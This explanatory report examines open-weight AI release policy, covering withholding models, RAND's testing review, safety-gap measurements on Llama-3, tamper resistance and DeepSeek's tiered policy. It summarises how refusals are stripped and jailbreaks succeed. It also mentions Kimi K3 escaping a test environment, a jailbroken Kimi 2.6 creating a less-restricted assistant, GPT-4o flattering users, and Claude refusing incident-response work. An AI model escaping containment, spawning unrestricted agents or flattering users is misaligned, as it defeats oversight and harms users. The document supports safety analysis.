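A developer that withholds a model's weights usually hopes to delay attackers and give defenders time to prepare. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that this works only against people who have no other route to a similar capability. A state agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal weights, train a model on another model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. A small defender often cannot do any of these, so withholding may delay the defender longer than the attacker.

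Commey turns this into a simple model. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, *λ*, so its average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the chance that it still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). A public release gives everyone the capability at once, so this chance also measures how much the release adds for that group, if the released model is equally useful to all groups. The table uses Commey's illustrative baseline rates, 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, over one year.

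| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Expected gain from release, where full access is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other route | No substitute | About 0% | About 1 |

In this example, release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether release is worthwhile then depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are, how much damage they do and how much protection defenders build. The order of the first two rows can also reverse. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than sophisticated attackers do, and release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for those attackers as for defenders.

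Removable safeguards still matter in this argument because Commey assumes they deter some casual misuse. They also hinder legitimate work, so a developer has to weigh the misuse they prevent against the defensive work they slow down. Hugging Face's experience is closer to this tradeoff than to the question of releasing weights, because it had access to Claude but not permission to use it for this task.

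#### Results that depend on the assumptions

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Early access does best with the baseline numbers. But across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards does best in 43.6% of cases, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

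These shares are not probabilities that each policy is right. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data. Controlled access wins in only 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Commey also keeps the order of the policies' wider benefits, such as privacy and competition, fixed in every case, with open weights ahead of controlled access. Someone who rejects that order has little reason to accept the resulting ranking of policies. The more reliable result is that every policy wins under some plausible-looking assumptions, so a developer who claims that withholding gains time needs evidence about who benefits from the delay.

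Early access helps only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate *μ*, attackers find a substitute at rate *λ*, and early access lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)). In Commey's baseline, *μ* is 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average. A two-week delay like the one for GLM-5.3 would succeed about 9% of the time. The real figure could be much higher if Z.ai's partners were already prepared, and the delay also gave Z.ai time to improve its own controls. But two weeks is short for an organisation that has to find flaws, write fixes, test them and persuade others to install them.

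#### What the incident does not show

Commey uses the Hugging Face incident as an illustration and keeps it out of the calculations. Because the intrusion came from OpenAI's internal evaluations, which ran with reduced safeguards, the incident does not show that ordinary hosted access caused the attack or that publishing weights would have prevented it. Nobody ran the same investigation with several models under matched conditions, so Commey notes that nobody can tell how often hosted models refuse such work, how long getting an exception takes, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the result.

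Hugging Face is also not a typical defender. Its business includes distributing open-weight models, so it had the hardware, the staff and a commercial interest in the lesson it drew. A small hospital might not be able to run a usable model on its own machines. Moonshot, for instance, recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running its open-weight Kimi K3. An investigation that a hosted model completes without problems is also unlikely to be reported, so refusals probably hinder investigations less often than published incidents suggest.

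One incident is enough to disprove the claim that enforced safeguards always favour defenders, but not to show that they usually hurt defenders. It justifies preparing for a refusal, because even a rare one can do harm while an attacker still has working credentials. Commey suggests that national response teams and operators of critical infrastructure use either a self-hosted model that they have checked in advance or an emergency mode on a hosted service. In that mode, the provider would approve an identified responder for one case, keep the work in an isolated space, record it in a log that nobody can alter undetected, and review it afterwards. The provider would also have to test whether an attacker with stolen credentials could gain access to the mode.

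Providers could use their own records to start measuring how common the problem is. They know how often their filters block the accounts of identified security teams and how long those teams wait for an exception.

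## RAND's review of pre-release testing in 37 model families

People who download a model can ignore its developer's advice, leave out the filters and remove the refusals. The safety of a release therefore depends on what the model can do without them. The developer has to find this out before publication, while it can still keep the weights private.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, May 2026) reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. A family is a group of related models, such as the different sizes of Llama. The paper argues that evaluations designed mostly for closed models fail to cover the risks specific to open weights, and it proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches, numbered PE1 to PE4.

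Only one of the 37 families fulfilled all four approaches. Most (at least 19) fulfilled none, and at most 17 fulfilled some but not all. RAND's abstract doesn't specify the four approaches or name the family that fulfilled them all. The totals count every family equally, so they don't show what share of the models in use were adequately tested.

### What tests for hosted models miss

A developer that misses a problem in a hosted model can often correct it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse that release.

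People may also use a different version of a model from the one its developer tested. Public repositories hold millions of models, and many are altered copies of relatively few originals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that nothing ensures that anyone tests an altered copy before using it, even if the original passed every test. People can alter the copies again, so the developer's results become less informative with each round of changes.

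A developer cannot test every future copy of its model, but it can fine-tune the model maliciously and examine how much harm the result could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach, which Wallace and colleagues used for gpt-oss. If the worst version the developer can produce is not very dangerous, most altered copies probably aren't either.

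According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, because nobody monitors their experiments. A company that publishes one model and sells access to a similar closed one therefore has a reason to check whether attacks on the open model also work on the closed one.

Not every model needs the most expensive of these tests. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* describes a separate framework, published in the journal Science, for deciding whether an evaluation justifies its burden on the developer, including computing power, staff effort and disruption to a launch. A small translation model hardly needs a test that assumes an attacker with millions of dollars, so the 36 families that fell short in RAND's review are probably not all equally worrying.

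### Missing reports and missing tests

Outsiders depend largely on what developers publish, and missing disclosure doesn't prove that a test never happened. Dombrowski and colleagues found, for example, that Meta reported assessing Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither its methods nor its results.

A reviewer's verdict on a developer can also depend on the date of the review, because developers can publish results late. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1. Two months later, DeepSeek published the detailed comparison of R1 with and without its filter.

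Published tests may also leave out how a model behaves once its safeguards are removed. Alibaba reported that Qwen-2.5 rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, the company had not tried to remove the model's safeguards before testing it.

OpenAI's account of gpt-oss was unusually full, but METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, wrote that OpenAI had not shared its risk thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them in advance. Without this information, outsiders can read the scores but cannot fully check the conclusion that the model stayed below the High level.

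An undisclosed test is almost as unhelpful as no test to a company choosing a model. The online retailer, for example, cannot use results it has never seen to decide which safeguards to add. The difference between private testing and no testing matters more to someone judging the developer, because a developer that tested privately may have had good grounds for releasing the model.

Thinking Machines, whose Inkling models came out after RAND's review period, disclosed more about its testing than most developers. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that four outside organisations got early access. FAR.AI tested for dangerous weapons and cybersecurity capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. The company also tested the effect of adversarial fine-tuning. The outside testers found no capabilities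 that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. This is a relative standard, like the one OpenAI applied to gpt-oss. DeepSeek has since pledged to test its models without filters.

Governments do not reliably make up for missing pre-release tests. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 only after Z.ai had published the weights.

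Independent researchers can also test open-weight models without the developer's permission, which is an advantage of open weights. Still, most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, as iAfrica notes. Outside tests run after the weights are published can warn deployers, but they come too late to inform the decision to publish.

### Measuring the gap in Llama-3

Developers can make part of this assessment with fairly few resources by using the Safety Gap Toolkit, which multiplies a model's compliance with harmful requests by its knowledge score.

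To measure compliance in biology, Dombrowski and colleagues asked each model 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, and another AI model judged whether each response complied. To measure knowledge, they used the biology part of a multiple-choice test with nearly 4,000 harmless questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The toolkit checks which of the four answer letters the model rates most probable, without waiting for a written answer, so it can record a choice even if the model would have refused to answer.

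They applied this method to five Llama-3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Knowledge scores rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. The table uses these same two rates for both models to show how much difference knowledge alone makes.

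| Llama-3 model | Knowledge score | Product at 5% compliance | Product at 95% compliance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | About 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | About 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

These figures understate the effect of size because they include points from guessing. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 55% then corresponds to a *k* of 40%, and a score of 85% to a *k* of 80%. Removing the points from guessing doubles the gap from 0.36 to 0.72.

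Removing the safeguards barely changed the knowledge scores. Meta's safety training had made the models less likely to provide information, but had not removed that information from them. The training also hid the difference between the models. With safeguards intact, the product stayed below 0.05 for most of them, so a developer that tested only those versions would have had little reason to treat the largest model more cautiously than the smallest.

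The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied much more often than the others before anyone altered it. When a model already refuses poorly, stripping its safeguards changes less. A small gap between the original and stripped versions can therefore mean either that the model has little relevant knowledge or that its safeguards never worked. Someone deciding whether to publish a model should look first at the figure for the stripped version.

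Removing safeguards sometimes damages a model in other ways. One of the toolkit's two methods lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other made hardly any difference, so an attacker does not necessarily end up with a worse model.

The trend with size is plausible, but the five models differ in more than size because they come from three Llama releases. Dombrowski and colleagues also had to test the largest model in compressed form and could use only one removal method on it. Their other family, Qwen-2.5, showed the same pattern, but two families from 2024 are a small sample. The knowledge test is also a weak measure of practical ability, since a model can pick the right answer and still give poor laboratory instructions.

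The evidence that refusals are easy to remove is stronger, since the team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI succeeded with all 21 models it tested.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to publish a model that knows less about dangerous subjects. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they process trillions of tokens of text. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove after pretraining, so the best time to keep it out is before pretraining begins.

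The strongest evidence comes from biology. The Singapore Consensus describes research in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing capabilities through fine-tuning as adding safeguards after pretraining did. Filtering delays this learning but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker with the right documents and enough computing power can still teach the model what the developer left out.

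OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had little measurable effect on its biology scores. Casper and colleagues infer from the mixed results that the filter's details matter. They cannot say which ones, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed or how much computing power the filter used.

One multi-stage filter that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

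It is hard to filter hazardous documents out of training data without also losing harmless ones. Suppose a collection of 100 million documents contains 100,000 hazardous ones. A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the others will discard 99,000 hazardous documents and about a million harmless ones. Many of those harmless documents will probably be about ordinary biology, because they look most like the hazardous ones. A thousand hazardous documents will also remain, and nobody knows whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filters.

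#### Why biology suits filtering better than cybersecurity

Filtering training data seems to work best when a developer removes a whole area of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues report less durable results for narrow scientific topics and for general behaviour, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. A model may be able to reconstruct a narrow topic from neighbouring ones, and a little further training easily changes behaviour, whatever the original data contained.

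Most customers would not notice if a model knew little about dangerous viruses, because it could still write letters, summarise contracts and fix software. Vaccine researchers would miss that knowledge, but a developer could offer them a model that has it through a hosted service with identity checks.

Cybersecurity is much harder to separate from ordinary work. A programmer needs to know how software fails to repair it, and an attacker uses the same knowledge to break in. Removing every document about security flaws would make a model worse at writing secure code, and the model might still learn to find flaws from general programming. Hugging Face needed a model that could analyse exploits when it investigated its own break-in. Casper and colleagues list these closely connected abilities as an unsolved problem for filtering.

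### Training that resists later modification

Developers can also try to make a finished model harder to change. Researchers usually measure this resistance by counting the steps of harmful fine-tuning a safeguard withstands, as *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains. In each step, the training program processes a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights.

Designers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. *TamperBench* (2026), which presents the testing software used on the 21 models, reports that the best defences withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) gave an even lower range, from a few dozen steps to perhaps a couple of hundred.

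Part of the difference comes from the tests. Research teams have used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. Dombrowski and colleagues add that small changes in the training settings can defeat a supposedly resistant safeguard. A designer who tries only a few settings may therefore greatly overestimate how well a defence works. TamperBench runs a standard set of attacks, which makes it harder to choose only those that favour the defence.

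Several hundred steps are not much of an obstacle. If each step took ten seconds, 300 would take 50 minutes, and a defence that lasted ten times as many steps would take a little over eight hours to remove. That might discourage someone who is curious, but it would not stop a determined group.

In a related approach called "unlearning", developers train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. So few examples could hardly teach a whole field from scratch, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model. This would explain why filtering the data before training has held up better.

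Better AI agents could weaken these defences further. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that agents able to do engineering work can supply the expertise an attacker lacks, so the defence would mainly add to the attacker's computing costs. This is an argument from a forum post, not a measurement, but agents already do much AI engineering, so developers should not count on attackers remaining unskilled.

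Defences against harmful training can also conflict with the reasons people choose open weights. The retailer wants a model it can easily adapt to its own support emails, so a useful defence has to block harmful training while still allowing this kind of adaptation. A hospital or security firm may also have legitimate reasons to train on material that looks harmful.

### Problems that remain unsolved

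A survey by Casper and colleagues lists 16 open technical problems in five areas: training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of altered models, staged release and tracking models after publication. Casper also co-wrote RAND's paper, so the survey does not independently confirm that paper's argument. However, the survey has more than 20 authors, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Hugging Face and several universities.

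Scale is one problem in filtering training data. Filters have to work across many languages and on images as well as text, and people disagree about what counts as harmful in context. A developer may also discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will develop from a given collection of documents. Language models sometimes combine information from several documents into knowledge that no single document states, so a filter that checks each document separately could approve all of them and still leave the model able to work out something dangerous. Removing one subject from the training data might also weaken the model in another that seems unrelated.

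Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, including training meant to resist it, so the realistic aim is to make this too difficult for most attackers. Developers then need tests that correctly estimate how difficult it is, and the gap between designers' claims and outside results shows that they do not yet have them.

In a staged release, a developer gives limited access to the model and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was a short version of this. A staged release works only if the developer is willing to change or cancel it when it finds a problem.

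After a model is published, researchers need ways to trace altered copies to the original and learn how people use them. This could show developers which safeguards people remove most often, and so what to change in their next model. Researchers would still miss copies that never leave a private computer.

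## DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

A pre-release test protects the public only if the developer will keep the weights private after a bad result. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek explained for the first time when it would withhold weights, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk (harm on the scale of a whole society). The company wrote that it remains committed to open weights, but that its most capable models must meet conditions before anyone can download them.

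The document stayed on DeepSeek's website for less than a day. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (Guancha 观察者网, 2026) reported on 4 December that it had disappeared, and described it from copies other people had saved. Guancha gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the document, changed its mind, or had some other reason. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng 程, 2026), published on the night the document appeared, gives the fullest account of its contents.

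### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each unreleased model in one of three tiers based on its benchmark results. It compares these results first with those of the strongest open-weight model, then with those of a reference set of frontier models (the most capable in the world), which may be available only through hosted services.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek makes these comparisons separately in four areas, so a model's overall ranking does not decide its tier. The areas are large-scale cyberattacks; making chemical or biological weapons easier to design, obtain or use; manipulation of large groups or of powerful decision-makers; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer a model, change it or shut it down.

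| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without the online service's filters, and approval by the company's ethics committee; DeepSeek also has to consider a staged release |
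| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a documented margin of safety, and the committee's approval |

At L2, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release, which should favour removing dangerous material from the training data over adding an output filter.

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the outcomes it treats as unacceptable, from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. According to Guancha, the red lines fall into five kinds across the four areas. DeepSeek judges how close a model comes to each red line by asking where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would help them.

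The margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after all safeguards. "Documented" means DeepSeek must record the finding in its internal files but need not publish it.

Cheng reports that DeepSeek records the severity and likelihood of each kind of harm, the uncertainty and its sources, how much the model adds to existing risk, and how much it contributes to a cumulative total. The last item responds to Wallace and colleagues' concern about small risks that add up over a series of releases.

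### An invented model in the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model called Heron and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores for more dangerous abilities.

| Area (invented scores) | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference | Heron | Heron's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risk | 45 | 65 | 40 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 55 | 75 | 60 | L2 |
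| Loss of control | 30 | 50 | 25 | L1 |

Anyone who downloads Heron gets all of its abilities, so its low score in biology cannot make up for its high score in cyberattacks. In practice, DeepSeek has to decide whether to publish the weights based on the strictest tier Heron reaches in any area.

Suppose the red line for cyberattacks is a 5% chance per year that the model helps someone shut down a power grid or a similar system. DeepSeek estimates Heron's remaining risk at 2%, which leaves a margin of three percentage points. But its experts think the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6%, and 6% would put Heron over the red line.

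Whether DeepSeek can publish Heron then depends on whether it measures the margin from its best estimate or its worst plausible one. No account of the policy specifies which estimate to use or a minimum margin, and Cheng considers measuring the margin a problem that the whole industry still has to solve.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It could also offer Heron only as a hosted service, because it assesses hosted services and downloadable weights separately. If a filter stopped 80% of harmful answers and the risk fell in proportion, Heron's risk range would drop to between 0.1% and 1.2%, low enough to pass as a hosted service, though it would still fail as a download.

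### Testing without the service's filters

DeepSeek tests downloadable models without its service's filters because the filters do not come with the weights. Its earlier jailbreak tests of R1 had shown how much protection the model loses without those filters.

TechNode reports that DeepSeek will run this test on every model it plans to publish, while Cheng lists the test as a condition for L2. If Cheng's narrower account is right, DeepSeek could publish an L1 model without measuring how it behaves on a user's own machine.

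The evaluations cover what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (刘, 2026) illustrates the second question by distinguishing a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that does.

This distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose weights only the provider can change. It is less reassuring for a model that people can download, because they can cheaply change its tendencies by fine-tuning it. A low score for willingness to attack applies to the copy DeepSeek tested, and an altered copy may behave quite differently.

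The test also seems to leave the model's refusals in place. Reporters say DeepSeek removes the service's filters, but none mentions the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. In the worked example near the start, a copy with neither refusals nor a filter produced ten times as many harmful answers as a copy that lacked only the filter. If DeepSeek tests only copies that still refuse, it could record a comfortable margin for a model that becomes much more dangerous after an afternoon of further training.

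#### What hosted services need

For its website and API, DeepSeek promises external guardrails in addition to the model's own safety training. It plans to keep measuring safety after launch. Guancha reports that if a safety metric falls below expectations or fluctuates unusually, DeepSeek will look for the cause and adjust the training data, the training method or the detection system.

None of the press accounts includes a pass mark for these guardrails or specifies whether the API has the same guardrails as the website. Developers who pay for the API need this information because FAR.AI's jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the official API succeeded almost every time in May 2026.

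#### What comes with a download

DeepSeek will publish a model card with each general-purpose model and, where appropriate, a technical report. These will list the risk areas DeepSeek tested, summarise its own and outside evaluators' results, and explain the release decision. That would partly answer the criticism in RAND's review of pre-release testing, since outsiders would see the company's reasoning. But DeepSeek will publish a model card only when it releases a model, so the public may learn nothing about the models it withholds.

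DeepSeek also says that its licences and acceptable use terms will cover the harms in the policy. R1's MIT licence has no such terms, and Chae and colleagues found that a separate use policy has little legal force alongside a permissive licence. DeepSeek may therefore have to choose between the MIT licence and enforceable limits on use.

After a release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about the model and accept feedback through a published contact address. This could improve its next model, but it gives the company no control over copies of the current one.

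### Who decides, and against what standard

The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The committee may invite outside experts. Its regular members all work for the company, and some of their teams benefit directly when it releases a popular model.

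Liu doubts whether companies will keep such safety promises when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek has a particular reason to publish because its reputation rests largely on open models. An employee who argues that Heron's margin is too small would be asking colleagues to give up a launch based on an uncertain estimate.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. This outside assessment is better than self-assessment alone, but DeepSeek chose Concordia, and Concordia co-wrote the framework that supplies DeepSeek's red lines. A mistake in the framework could therefore easily go undetected in both DeepSeek's own assessment and Concordia's.

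#### Tiers that move

A model's tier depends partly on its rivals. If another company published an open-weight model that scored 62 for manipulation, Heron would drop from L2 to L1 in that area. If the frontier reference for cyberattacks rose to 80, Heron's 72 would put it in L2, and an open-weight rival with a score of 75 would then put it in L1, with no change in Heron's ability to attack a power grid.

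A reasonable argument for this is that once people can download a stronger model, withholding a weaker one prevents little harm but still deprives everyone who would have used it well. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with other open models.

The red lines are the only fixed limit in the system, but DeepSeek does not require a red-line analysis at L1. If the strongest open-weight model were already over a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker model without doing the analysis. Its record of cumulative contributions might reveal the problem, but someone at the company would still have to act on it.

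Relative tiers also give a company with an L3 model a reason to wait, because it can release the model as L1 once a competitor publishes a stronger one. If several companies follow the same rule, the least cautious one effectively sets the standard for all of them.

Conversely, if rivals stop publishing their strongest weights, the open-weight reference will stop rising, and more of DeepSeek's new models will reach L2 or L3.

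### The November framework and staged release

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, starts from the same red lines. DeepSeek appears to have drawn on it directly because, according to Cheng's account, the company lists the benefits of open weights in almost the same words and the same order.

Tse and colleagues add yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safeguards before a model gets near a red line. They also argue that developers should set the triggers for action more conservatively for open weights. Filters and access checks can reduce some of the risk from a hosted service, whereas a dual-use ability in a download is more likely to cause harm that nobody stops. For Heron, this would mean a larger margin for the download than for the service, even with the same red line.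 DeepSeek's separate assessments would allow a larger margin, but no account of its policy mentions one.

The two documents also cover different risks. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk compared with offering the same model as a service. DeepSeek includes it, which makes sense for a policy that also covers hosted models.

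Tse and colleagues estimate risk using the three considerations in DeepSeek's red-line analysis and a fourth, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand the harm. Under this approach, a release can become safer even if the model stays the same. For example, if Heron can find flaws in power-grid software, its risk falls once the operators fix them.

The best argument for a staged release is that a developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, so it makes sense to start with hosted access, which it can reverse. DeepSeek might offer Heron to selected security teams first, then to all API customers, and publish the weights last. At each stage it could watch for misuse, collect jailbreaks and give defenders time to fix the vulnerabilities Heron finds.

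Z.AI did some of this in August, when it reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the weights. Judging by Commey's model, Z.AI's two-week delay was probably too short for many of those organisations to act.

A hosted trial also cannot show what people will do once they can change the weights. To learn that, a developer would have to give the weights to a few trusted researchers under contract and accept the risk of a leak. DeepSeek promises only to consider a staged release at L2, so it could publish an L2 model all at once without breaking its policy.

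### Withheld weights and weaker attack abilities in China

Other Chinese developers had already begun to hold back some capabilities when DeepSeek published its policy. In a report carried by Business Standard, journalists Ding and Anderson describe several recent models with less ability to attack computer systems and more ability to defend them.

| Developer | Model | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
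| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Released it without the weights |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Reduced its cyber functions before release |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Took a similar approach to Tencent |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | Delayed the weights, then published them |

TechNode also reported on 4 December that Alibaba had released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, so people can still download and customise a Qwen model, but not the full version of the best one. Keeping the flagship's weights private is the most secure of the four approaches as long as nobody steals them, but it is also the one under which users lose the most. For example, a hospital that must keep its data in-house can't use the flagship because it can't run the model itself.

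Tencent and Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack-related material from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk. Filtering is also less suited to cybersecurity than to biology. Outsiders therefore need to test any claim that a model has become worse at attack and better at defence, including after the model is fine-tuned.

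These companies have practical reasons for concern. The security company CrowdStrike reported in the autumn that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

#### The draft export ban

China's Ministry of Commerce created another reason in the autumn, when it announced plans to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also limit the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading".

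People in every country can download weights from a public website, so it would be hard to publish a model in China without also exporting it. If the ban covers open weights, a developer might have to either withhold them or limit downloads to China, which is close to impossible once copies circulate. For models with strong attack abilities, the state would then make the decision that DeepSeek now assigns to its own committee. Heron could be illegal to export even if it had a documented margin of safety.

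A developer could waive its own policy to meet a launch date, but it could not waive an export ban. However, a ban also serves other aims. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. A government guarding such assets might allow a dangerous model at home and block the export of a useful one, so an export ban is a poor substitute for a safety test.

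Beijing still encourages openness in general. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping urging an audience in Shanghai in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he also warned about AI's rapid advance. He spoke the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had just taken first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard.

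### The dispute over openness

More than 70 companies in the United States, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed the July 2026 letter that urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks", according to CBS News, but argued that a ban is the wrong response.

Their main argument was that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argued that open models make AI more accessible and transparent, and let people find and fix vulnerabilities.

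Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. CBS News reports that in a blog post a few days later, he disputed that openness helps people build safeguards and wrote that it was "at least as likely" to make the job harder.

Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in supports the argument about defence, because it used a self-hosted model after Claude had refused much of the work. The case is weaker evidence against every kind of restriction, since Hugging Face needed a capable model that would analyse attack code, not the strongest model on the day of its release.

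The claim about fixing vulnerabilities is only half right, because open weights make safeguards easier to study but harder to keep in place. Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, spent a week on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 and jailbroke it. The model then set up a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot and had received no answer when CBS News wrote about it. Even if Moonshot corrects the model, people who prefer the old version can keep it, and Amodei's doubt is most convincing on this point.

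Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones.

DeepSeek's policy is compatible with the letter, because a company that withholds its own model does not restrict anyone else. But DeepSeek also concedes one point made by critics of open weights, that some models may be too dangerous to publish even when their developer believes in openness. China's draft export ban is harder to reconcile with the letter, because it would take the choice of whether to publish away from developers.
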